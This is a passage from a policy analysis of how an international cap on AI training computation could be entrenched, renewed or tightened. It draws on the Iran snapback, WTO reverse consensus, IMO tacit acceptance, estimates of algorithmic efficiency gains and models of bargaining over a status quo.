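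Even if each state is unlikely to refuse renewal, the chance that the cap lapses grows with each renewal date. The table gives the chance that the cap is still in force after twenty years. It assumes that at each renewal date each state supports the cap with the probability in the left-hand column, independently of the other state and of its own earlier decisions. For the permanent cap, the two states consider repeal every two years, and the cap ends only if both want it to.

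| Each state supports the cap | Two-year term | Five-year term | Permanent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 15% | 53% | 91% |
| 95% of the time | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| 99% of the time | 83% | 94% | Over 99% |

Governments hold their positions for longer than assumed in the table. A cap that had survived three renewals would therefore be more likely to survive the fourth, and the real figures for the short terms would be higher. The permanent cap would do worse than shown if either state could withdraw from the treaty. Even so, the gap in the top row is very large, given that the two states have the same preferences under both rules.

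The United States would also have to decide who can renew an AI cap. In 2021 the American and Russian governments extended New START without a new Senate vote because the treaty already provided for the extension. If each renewal of an AI cap counted as a new treaty, it would need two-thirds of the Senate, and 34 senators could end the cap at any of its two-year renewals. The founding text should therefore let the president renew the cap, although a president could then end it alone by not renewing it.

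Both governments would prepare for expiry as well as renewal. A cap on training runs does not stop developers from buying chips, so they could build up computing power while the cap was in force and start a much larger run the day after it ended. The krill fleet needed only one season to move to the Peninsula. If each government saw the other side accumulating chips, it might refuse to renew only because it expected the other to refuse.

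Deciding on renewal early would reduce this danger. If the two states had to decide a year before expiry, a refusal would leave twelve months for talks while the cap still held. A two-year term is short for such a scheme because governments would have to decide after only one year of experience, whereas a four-year term would give them three. The inspectors' mandate should also outlast the cap by at least a year, so that each government could see whether the other was starting a large run.

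## Rules that take effect unless they are rejected

Negotiators can also write a restriction in advance and let it take effect unless members vote to stop it. A state with a veto can then protect the restriction by vetoing any decision to stop it. The Security Council used this design for sanctions on Iran, and the WTO uses it for rulings in trade disputes. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, uses a milder version without vetoes. In all three bodies, opponents who could not stop a rule at the automatic step found another step that still required agreement.

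### The Iran snapback

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, several of which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran made a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work and accept inspections in exchange for an end to the sanctions.

Western governments worried that once the sanctions ended, Russia or China could veto new ones if Iran cheated. So the negotiators agreed on a *snapback*, a procedure that restores earlier restrictions automatically unless a vote stops it. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, set out the procedure.

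1. A state that had joined the deal told the Council of an issue that it believed to be significant non-performance.
2. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions.
3. If it passed none, the old sanctions came back at midnight after the thirtieth day.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, so one state could restore the sanctions and then veto any later attempt to lift them. Germany had no veto, so it could start the process but needed France, Britain or the United States to finish it. If nobody had used the snapback by 18 October 2025, the old sanctions would have ended permanently.

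Galbraith divides such a trigger into three parts, each of which negotiators can adjust.

| Part | Resolution 2231 | Other possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it | Any one of seven states | Two permanent members, a majority of the Council, the Secretary-General |
| On what standard | The state's own belief that there is significant non-performance | Anything from complete discretion to a precise test |
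| How fast it works | 30 days | At once, or after months or years |

The Council had used narrower triggers before. In 1999, it decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden. That trigger left him little to judge, whereas the one in Resolution 2231 depended on the opinion of a single government. Galbraith thinks the loose standard was justified in this case despite its drawbacks, because there might have been no deal without it, but recommends a higher threshold in most other cases.

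The first dispute was over who could use the snapback. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members disagreed. Washington declared the sanctions restored a month later, but almost no other government applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

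### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and Britain notified the Council in August 2025, with less than two months left before the snapback expired. They had offered to support a later end date if Iran returned to serious negotiations, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and resumed cooperation with the UN's nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran signed a new agreement with the IAEA on 9 September, but the three governments thought it was too little. The deadline may have made a compromise harder, because they would have lost the power to trigger the snapback if they had waited past October.

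On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The draft needed nine votes in favour, so no veto was needed to block it.

The outcome still depended on the default. If the same fifteen governments had voted on imposing the sanctions, nine would probably have voted in favour, the minimum needed, but Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution.

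A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, and lost by the same vote. France objected that Iran would not disclose the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that the Russian delegate then said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and that Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions "null and void".

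Russia and China argue that the European states had broken the deal and so could not invoke it, and that the sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. Britain replies that the resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed Iran was in serious breach. The wording supports Britain. But a trigger that depends on one state's belief is easy to use, and other states can easily dismiss its use as a pretext. No court has ruled on the dispute.

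### Sanctions without a working committee

The snapback also revived a Security Council committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report violations. Neither could work without new decisions, so this time the default favoured Russia and China. By September 2026, a year after its revival, the committee had still not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Council members had not agreed on a chair for the committee, and that China and Russia had rejected all eight experts UN officials proposed for the panel.

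The panel's mandate needed renewal that month even though it had never started work. On 17 September eleven members voted to extend it for a year, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. The result resembles the one for North Korea, where sanctions also continued after the panel that monitored them ended. Britain says the sanctions still bind every UN member. The American delegate said the panel would have exposed forbidden defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. If so, Russia had its own reason to keep the panel from working.

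The sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, its first referral of Iran in twenty years, after Iran denied inspectors access. Iran's noncompliance is weak evidence about how well the sanctions work, because the United States also had its own sanctions on Iran and had attacked it in June 2025 and again in 2026. The episode does show that a snapback can restore a rule while its opponents can still block inspectors from checking compliance.

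### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

A government that accuses another of breaking trade rules can ask a panel of experts to decide. Before 1995, under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's report became binding only if every member agreed to adopt it, so the losing government could block it. Many losing governments let reports through anyway, but in 1993 and 1994 the European Community blocked two reports against its banana import policy, which favoured growers in former colonies over those in Latin America.

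The WTO reversed the rule. Under *reverse consensus*, members adopt a report unless all of them agree to reject it. The winner has no reason to agree, so adoption is in practice automatic. When a WTO panel and then its appeal judges ruled against the European banana rules in 1997, the Europeans could not block adoption. But they were slow to comply, and the dispute did not formally end until 2012.

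Since losers could no longer block rulings, the founders gave them a right to appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. Members appointed the judges by ordinary consensus, so one government could keep a seat empty. The United States complained for years that the judges were exceeding their powers, especially in cases about American duties on cheap imports. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. By December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear a case.

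Because the appeals court has no judges, a losing member can again block a ruling by appealing it, since members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending. Indonesia appealed a ruling against its ban on nickel ore exports in 2022, and the United States appealed rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2023. About 130 members have repeatedly proposed to restart the appointment of judges, and the United States has refused each time. Some members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but this does not help members with a case against the United States.

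The United States objected to the judges' conduct as well as to losing cases, and other governments shared some of its objections. Governments had no way to reject a single ruling, so one that thought the court had gone wrong could only negotiate or stop the whole court. Members might have kept the court running by letting judges stay in office until they were replaced, as the International Court of Justice does. The United States would then have had to persuade others to remove judges instead of waiting for their terms to end.

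### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The IMO has 176 members with one vote each. It once required two-thirds of a treaty's parties to accept an amendment in writing, and according to the organisation, most amendments adopted this way never took effect. *Tacit acceptance* replaced this procedure for many technical rules. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, an adopted amendment takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object by a set date. Parties have at least ten months to object, and the amendment takes effect six months after the deadline.

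No state has a veto in this procedure, but states with more registered tonnage have more weight. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where many foreign owners register their ships, together hold more than 40 per cent of the total. But for most governments, doing nothing counts as consent. This works well for amendments on which they have no strong view, and it gives shipping companies a reliable date to prepare for.

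The IMO's attempt to put a price on ships' greenhouse-gas emissions was a much harder test of tacit acceptance. Its Net-Zero Framework would set annual limits on emissions from ships' fuel, and ships that exceeded them would pay into a fund. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* puts the expected revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. In April 2025 members approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. They planned to adopt it that October so that it could take effect in 2027.

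*Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) argues that the United States opposes the framework mainly because American officials would neither collect nor spend the money. It cites an estimated cost of only about $15 per American a year by 2030. Before the October meeting, the Trump administration threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on individual officials.

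At the meeting the United States asked members to switch the framework to explicit acceptance, under which two-thirds of the parties would have to accept it in writing. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that American delegates called this a simple way to address worries about such a divisive measure, and accused the framework's supporters of using tacit acceptance to stifle debate. Supporters replied that nobody had questioned tacit acceptance until that week. China, which had backed the framework the day before, appeared to favour the American request.

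The two procedures differ in how they count governments that do nothing. About 108 states had joined the relevant part of MARPOL. Under tacit acceptance, opponents would have needed objections from 36 of them, or from states with half the tonnage, to block the framework, and 16 states had voted against the draft in April. Under explicit acceptance, supporters would have needed 72 written acceptances to bring it into force, nine more than the votes in favour. The 24 states that abstained would in effect have counted for the framework under tacit acceptance and against it under explicit acceptance.

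Members never voted on the American request. Saudi Arabia first moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework* reports. Opponents needed only a simple majority to adjourn, whereas adoption needed two-thirds. Tacit acceptance was never used, since it applies only after members have adopted an amendment, and until then the old rules remain the default.

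*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from BIMCO, a large association of shipping companies, notes that the draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance. With explicit acceptance, some duties might have applied before the law containing them was in force. The paper also stresses that the members never decided to abandon tacit acceptance, so the meeting set no precedent.

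In March 2026 the United States formally asked the IMO to drop the Net-Zero Framework and demanded explicit acceptance for any replacement. In its paper, quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*, it called tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". The objection is partly reasonable, because governments adopted tacit acceptance for matters such as equipment standards, and a global charge on fuel is a much larger commitment.

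In December 2026, members put off adoption for a second time. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that they approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. The outline reopens the emissions targets and would let companies invest in cleaner shipping, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. The original framework is technically still under consideration, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026), but the expected start has slipped from 2027 to 2029. Most members still support the framework's core design, but its supporters are the ones making concessions, because the default is that ships pay no global charge.

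### A cap that one state can tighten

An AI agency could borrow the snapback to tighten a cap that is too loose and locked in. Suppose its treaty sets a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and lists a stricter one of 10²⁵. Any council member can notify the others that it believes the current cap has become dangerous. The stricter cap takes effect 30 days later unless the council votes to keep the current one. Any member can veto that vote.

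In the bargaining example, where China prefers 25 and the United States 29, a cap of 27 would normally be locked. With the trigger, China can lower the cap to 25 without American consent, and its ordinary veto then keeps it there. The trigger is useless to the United States in this example, but would help it in the same way if the preferences were reversed.

The listed cap also affects bargaining before anyone uses the trigger. If the treaty listed 24, China would prefer it to 27, because 24 is one step from its preferred cap of 25 and 27 is two. The United States would then do better to agree to 26 than to wait for a notice. If the treaty listed 22, which is three steps from 25, China would rather keep 27, so its threat to use the trigger would not be credible. A treaty that listed several steps, such as 26, 25 and 24, would be more likely to include one that a worried state would use.

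The negotiators would have to agree on these steps at the start, because an AI agency would have no earlier restrictions to restore. In Iran's case, the old sanctions were already written, and Russia and China had voted for them years earlier. Listing the steps in the treaty would at least spare governments from drafting a cap during an emergency.

#### False alarms and abuse

A single-state trigger makes it unlikely that a dangerous cap will stay in place, but it causes more false alarms. Suppose, as before, that each of two states independently misjudges 20 per cent of cases. The table compares three rules for tightening the cap. In the middle row, the agency's technical staff must confirm the state's claim, and they are also wrong 20 per cent of the time.

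| Who must call for the stricter cap | Cap tightens when the current one is dangerous | Cap tightens when the current one is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Either state | 96% | 36% |
| Either state, and the technical staff agree | 77% | 7% |
| Both states | 64% | 4% |

Self-interest makes false alarms much more common. If each state also acted for its own advantage 30 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of vetoes, the single-state rule would tighten a safe cap 69 per cent of the time. Confirmation by the staff would cut this to about 14 per cent, if the staff were really independent.

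The Iran and WTO cases suggest that a reluctant state would next refuse to appoint technical staff, or to approve their budget, so that nobody could confirm a claim. The treaty could prevent this by keeping staff in office until members agree on replacements and by treating a failure to rule within 30 days as confirmation. No voting rule, however, would stop a state from pressuring experts from its own country.

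Limiting each state to, say, one notice every two years would also help, because it would discourage states from using a notice for a minor advantage. The limit could leave a state without a notice when it needed one, so the treaty might restore a used notice if the technical staff later judged the alarm justified.

#### A rival frozen out

The same cap can restrict one side far more than the other. Suppose American companies are training models at 10²⁷ FLOP and Chinese companies have reached only 10²⁵. China could trigger the stricter cap without holding back its own developers and stop the Americans from going further.

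The leading state could also abuse the trigger. If an American company had just finished a run at 10²⁷, the United States could trigger a cap of 10²⁵. The company would keep its model, and no Chinese company could train one like it. The treaty could bar a state from giving notice for a year after its own developers finished a run above the stricter cap. But a state might have learned of the danger from that run, so the bar should not apply if the state also stopped using the model.

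AI developers could also use the 30-day wait to rush through large runs before the stricter cap applies. Galbraith warns that countries at war might similarly step up their attacks if a trigger were due to end their permission to use force after 60 days. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100 chips, 100,000 of them would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, 27 times the stricter cap. The agency could prevent this by forbidding new runs above the stricter cap from the day of the notice, with the council voting during the 30 days on whether to lift the ban. This is closer to the 30-day emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which also takes effect at once. But even an unjustified notice would then stop a rival's largest new runs for a month.

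#### Refusal to comply

A veto holder bound by the stricter cap could deny that the notice was valid, as Russia and China did over Iran. The United States, for instance, could call China's evidence worthless and keep training at 10²⁷.

A more precise standard would make this harder. The trigger could depend on a result that inspectors from both countries can check, such as a model passing a listed test of its ability to help build biological weapons, rather than on a state's belief. Governments would then argue about a measurement. But the trigger would miss any danger that the treaty's drafters had not thought to list.

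The response to a refusal should also not depend on a council vote, since the offending state could veto it. If China had agreed to export more rare-earth minerals in return for an American cap, it could stop the exports itself. But it might hesitate to abandon the whole agreement, because in the bargaining example a cap of 27 is still better for China than no cap. It might instead accept American defiance and observe the old cap too. The treaty should therefore keep the old cap binding on any state that disputes the stricter one. Otherwise a quarrel over a notice could leave the two governments disagreeing about whether any cap applied, as they now disagree about the sanctions on Iran.

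## Fixed limits that weaken as AI methods improve

A cap on training computation can weaken even if every state obeys it and nobody changes it. The cap limits arithmetic steps, but governments care about what the finished models can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of steps. *Drift* is a change in a rule's effect while its wording stays the same.

Drift can turn a restrictive default into a permissive one. In the bargaining example, China prefers a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and the United States prefers 10²⁹. Suppose each preference is really for the capability that this much computation would have produced in the founding year, and that the treaty sets the cap at 10²⁵. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a run at the cap matches a founding-year run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, and of 10²⁹ after just over five years.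 The United States then has the limit it wanted, even though China can veto any increase in the number. China could propose a lower number every year, but the United States would veto it each time.

### Holding a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP steady

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would then have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to allow no more capability than before. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, the cap would have to drop 216-fold over the same three years, to about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

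That second figure is less than half of 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no permission. Sixteen H100 chips would reach it in a little over three days, so inspectors would have to watch clusters that the draft does not cover. Scher and colleagues accept that the minimum size of cluster needing inspection shrinks as fast as the cap should be lowered, and that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable once that happened.

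Lowering the cap late may not undo the harm. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that a state may have no way to prove it has deleted every copy. If a veto delays a lower cap by a year and someone trains a dangerous model in that year, lowering the cap afterwards does not get rid of the model.

### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The study looked only at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

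Epoch AI's central estimate, published in December 2025, is higher, at sixfold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then estimated how much capability extra computation buys and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold because they had enough data on only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series. Two of the families imply four- or fivefold a year and the third implies twentyfold.

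According to the same work, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year on the scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and better methods alone could add about 0.3 points a year with computation held constant. On those figures, a fixed cap on computation would slow progress to a little over half its previous pace.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much higher estimate the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first-named author of the draft treaty, tracks the models that reached each score on a benchmark index with the least computation. The computation needed to reach a given score fell 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the scores and 16-fold on the median. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

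Some of the trend lines behind these figures rest on only two or three models, and one implies a 30,000-fold fall in a year. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two wasteful models explained the result. Scher removed them and still got 44-fold and 16-fold. The critic withdrew the point but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. The critic still expected the computation needed for a particular high benchmark score to fall about thirteenfold over the next year, while Scher expected twentyfold.

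Scher measured how quickly others catch up with a capability after someone first reaches it. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the catch-up rate matters most at first, since developers have already trained stronger models with more computation. Once models under the cap match the strongest existing models, developers will have no better model to copy, and the cap should weaken more slowly.

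Later estimates have not narrowed the range much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and counts the later stages of training as well as the first. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) and found that improvements shared across the field cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. However, the smallest model from a major developer that could reach one modest score shrank 50-fold in about two years. The table shows what the central estimates would mean for the cap.

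| Yearly fall in computation needed | Given by | Cap needed after three years | Time until a 10²² run matches the original cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 years |

The cap on training runs might itself slow the improvement in methods that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains from better methods between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations that help more as training runs grow. If so, holding runs at 10²⁴ FLOP would hold back those gains. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also credits much of the progress to better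 training data, which a cap on computation does not obviously restrict.

Drift could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the evaluation organisation METR found that benchmark scores for models from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it. The finding covers only one company, and benchmark scores measure efficiency only indirectly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, a treaty that assumed the rates of progress from 2023 to 2025 could fall behind.

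### A cap that falls on a schedule

The founders could write a treaty that lowers the cap by a set factor every year. Each veto holder would then have to consent only once. After that, the cap would fall by default, and a state that wanted to cancel a reduction would need the other veto holder's agreement.

The founders would have to guess years in advance how fast AI methods will improve. The table shows how much the capability allowed by the cap would have changed after three years, for different guessed and actual rates of improvement.

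| Actual yearly fall in computation needed | Cap never changes | Cap falls 3-fold a year | Cap falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 times looser | 3.4 times stricter | 125 times stricter |
| 3-fold | 27 times looser | No change | 37 times stricter |
| 6-fold | 216 times looser | 8 times looser | 4.6 times stricter |
| 10-fold | 1,000 times looser | 37 times looser | No change |
| 20-fold | 8,000 times looser | 296 times looser | 8 times looser |

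Lowering a cap on a schedule usually works better than keeping it fixed, even if the schedule rests on a poor guess of how fast AI methods improve. If errors in either direction are equally bad and are measured in powers of ten, a cap that falls threefold a year stays closer to the founders' intention than a fixed cap whenever the actual rate of improvement is above about 1.7-fold a year. Every central estimate of the rate is higher than that. A cap that falls tenfold a year is riskier, because it does worse than a fixed cap if the actual rate is threefold. A wrong guess in either direction would also be hard to correct, because one state will often gain from it and can veto the correction.

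A schedule for lowering the cap also has to stop at the smallest run that inspectors can detect, because a lower cap binds only the states that choose to obey.

### A cap tied to tested capability

A cap could instead apply to what models can do, which in principle would stop it from weakening as methods improve. Veto holders would have to agree on the tests at the start and later accept the results. But a test can only examine a model that exists, and by then a dangerous model may already have been copied. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

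The tests can also become outdated. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within months or years: the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. The agency would then need new tests, and a state content with the old tests could veto the new ones.

A more modest version would use tests to adjust the computing limit. Each year inspectors would measure how much computation a permitted model needs to reach a fixed score, and as that amount fell, the cap would fall in proportion. Inspectors would not have to test anything dangerous. But the size of each cut would depend heavily on the formula, as the gap between sixfold and sixtyfold estimates shows, and each state would argue for the formula that suited it.

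### A ban on research into better methods

A research ban tries to slow the improvement in AI methods that weakens fixed limits. Scher and colleagues want one because sudden jumps, which might come with little warning, are a danger as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at a threefold improvement a year. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

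The ban would require veto holders to let rivals inspect their laboratories as well as their data centres. The proposed methods include interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and watching for specialists who disappear from public work. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make monitoring easier. But a government that shuts inspectors out of its military data centres would probably shut them out of classified research too. A ban on human researchers would also do much less if AI systems could do the work.

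A list of forbidden techniques would leave every new technique legal by default until both states agreed to add it. The draft treaty instead uses a list of permitted techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP, so a new method stays off limits there until the agency approves it. Developers could use any technique below that threshold, and once AI methods improved enough, the dangerous runs would fall below it.

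### A technical body that adjusts the number

Nobody can predict how fast AI methods will improve, so it would suit the cap to have expert staff revise it as evidence came in. They could learn how fast methods were improving from permitted runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. But under the draft treaty's thirty-day rule, either state could bring back the old, weakened cap by withholding consent.

To keep the cap from weakening as methods improve, the number the staff set would have to stand until both states voted to change it. Veto holders would keep their veto over loosening the cap but lose it over tightening. They would be giving up much more than under a schedule, because they could not know in advance how far the cap would fall. They could limit the risk by allowing the staff to cut the cap by no more than, say, twentyfold a year.

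A schedule and a technical body would work better together than either would alone. The treaty could automatically lower the cap threefold every year and let the body's staff deepen the cut within that limit. If a reluctant state then blocked appointments to the body, as the United States did with the WTO's judges, the cap would still fall threefold a year.

### When a cap becomes too strict

Safety methods improve as well. Developers may learn to control models that would have been too dangerous in the founding year, and a fixed cap can then become needlessly strict. Suppose better safety methods raise the capability that developers can safely handle tenfold a year, again measured in founding-year computation, while training methods improve only threefold. After three years the safe level is 1,000 times as high, but the cap allows only 27 times as much capability, so it is about 37 times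 too strict.

Lowering the cap on a schedule makes this worse. If the cap drops threefold a year, it allows no more capability than at the start and is 1,000 times too strict, because the schedule cancels the drift that would have loosened it while safety improved. When safety methods and training methods improve at the same rate, a fixed cap stays exactly right.

Each year, the cap should fall by a factor equal to the improvement in training methods divided by the improvement in safety. If training methods improve sixfold a year and safety threefold, the cap should be halved. The improvement in safety is even harder to estimate than the improvement in training methods, because researchers have no agreed measure of how much more capability a safety method makes manageable. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift their restrictions after a years-long record of solving safety problems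 and an established consensus that the methods work. Either veto holder could say that the record was too short or the consensus too weak.

The founders could reduce this risk by letting the technical body skip a scheduled cut when safety evidence justified it, but not raise the cap. If each year's scheduled cut were sixfold, one mistaken skip would leave the cap about six times looser than intended. The body could correct that the following year if its rules allowed a 36-fold cut.

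## Whether states would accept a limit they cannot undo

A government that fears getting stuck with an outdated cap can refuse to sign the treaty. The default in the founding negotiation is no agency, and the United States and China can each preserve that default by staying out. The harder a cap is to remove, the more a government risks by signing, so trying to entrench a cap could result in no cap. This is the main objection to entrenchment, and it applies even if both governments want a cap today.

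### A cap that both states want today

Suppose states A and B are considering a cap on training runs. For the first few years, the cap would be worth +2 to each, compared with having no cap. After that, there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, the cap is still worth +2 to both. In the other, A's developers are so close to a commercial or military breakthrough that the cap is worth −8 to A, though still +2 to B.

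If the cap is permanent, B can veto its repeal. A then expects 2 + ½ × 2 − ½ × 8 = −1. Staying out is worth 0, so A refuses to sign, although the cap would suit it for years. If the cap lapses unless both states renew it, A can let it lapse in the bad case and get 0 instead of −8. Each state then expects 2 + ½ × 2 = 3, and both sign. B would prefer the permanent cap, from which it expects 4, but A would not sign it.

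A refuses the permanent cap, but it would sign if it thought the bad case was less than 40 per cent likely, or if it gave the later years less than two-thirds of the weight of the early ones. A leader close to leaving office might therefore accept a permanent cap that a more far-sighted government would reject.

However, the lapsing cap ends when A wants out, which may be when the danger is greatest. The breakthrough that makes the cap burdensome for A could be a method for building a system that threatens everyone. Suppose the cap is worth 12 to B in the bad case instead of 2. B then expects 9 from a permanent cap and still only 3 from one that lapses.

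B could therefore compensate A for accepting a permanent cap. If B gave A something worth 5 at signing, such as access to a market, each state would expect 4, more than the 3 it expects from the lapsing cap. This works only if B recognises the danger years ahead and has something to offer. Other countries that would share the harm have no part in the bargain, so B would probably be willing to offer less than the cap is worth to all the countries it protects.

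### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Economists have studied this problem mainly in national budgets. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) distinguish mandatory spending, which continues until lawmakers change it, from discretionary spending, which stops unless they reach a new agreement. A permanent cap resembles mandatory spending, and a cap with a sunset clause is closer to discretionary spending.

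*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) models bargaining in which circumstances change and each decision becomes the next default. In one example, a recession leads every party to favour more public spending for a while. Fiscal conservatives may still vote against it, because they expect their opponents to veto a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. In a boom, those opponents may refuse cuts that they would otherwise accept.

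In the model, two players choose between two policies in every round, and their preferences shift from round to round. The existing policy stays unless both vote to replace it, so each player considers how its vote affects the next default as well as which policy it wants now. In one example, both players favour the same policy on average, one strongly and the other barely. Their preferences conflict in about a third of rounds, but they vote for opposite policies in about three-quarters of all rounds.

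The extra disagreement is self-reinforcing. A player who expects frequent disagreement has more reason to hold on to a favourable default, so it votes against change more often. Its opponent then expects more disagreement and does the same. If the players are patient enough and their preferences differ enough, they almost never agree, even in rounds when both would gain immediately from a change. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that such gridlock can arise between very patient players whose preferences are almost the same.

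If the default is fixed in advance and no vote can change it, players vote for what they want in each round. Dziuda and Loeper therefore recommend sunset clauses. They also found that a lasting default did better in some cases where circumstances changed rarely, but the advantage was small in their examples. They caution that a fixed default benefits the players as a group, but not necessarily each of them.

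Another of the paper's examples bears directly on entrenchment. Three voters repeatedly choose between two policies, and they need a simple majority to adopt one of them but unanimity to drop it. That policy could represent a cap.

| Voting rule | Share of rounds with the cap in force |
|---|---|
| Majority to adopt and majority to repeal | 31% |
| Majority to adopt, unanimity to repeal, voters consider only the current round | 45% |
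| Majority to adopt, unanimity to repeal, voters look ahead | 0.04% |

When a majority can adopt a cap but repeal requires unanimity, voters who look ahead know that the cap's strongest supporter could block its repeal. The middle voter, whose support the majority needs, therefore almost never votes to adopt it. The rule does favour adoption when voters think only about the present. By the same calculation, a cap already in force at the start would last about 750 rounds on average.

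The same reluctance could make states slower to tighten limits once an agency exists, since each stricter cap would become the next default. Dziuda and Loeper suspect a similar effect in the US Congress, where the Senate's Byrd Rule makes it harder to raise the deficit than to cut it. Lawmakers who want to be able to spend more in a future recession may resist cuts in good years.

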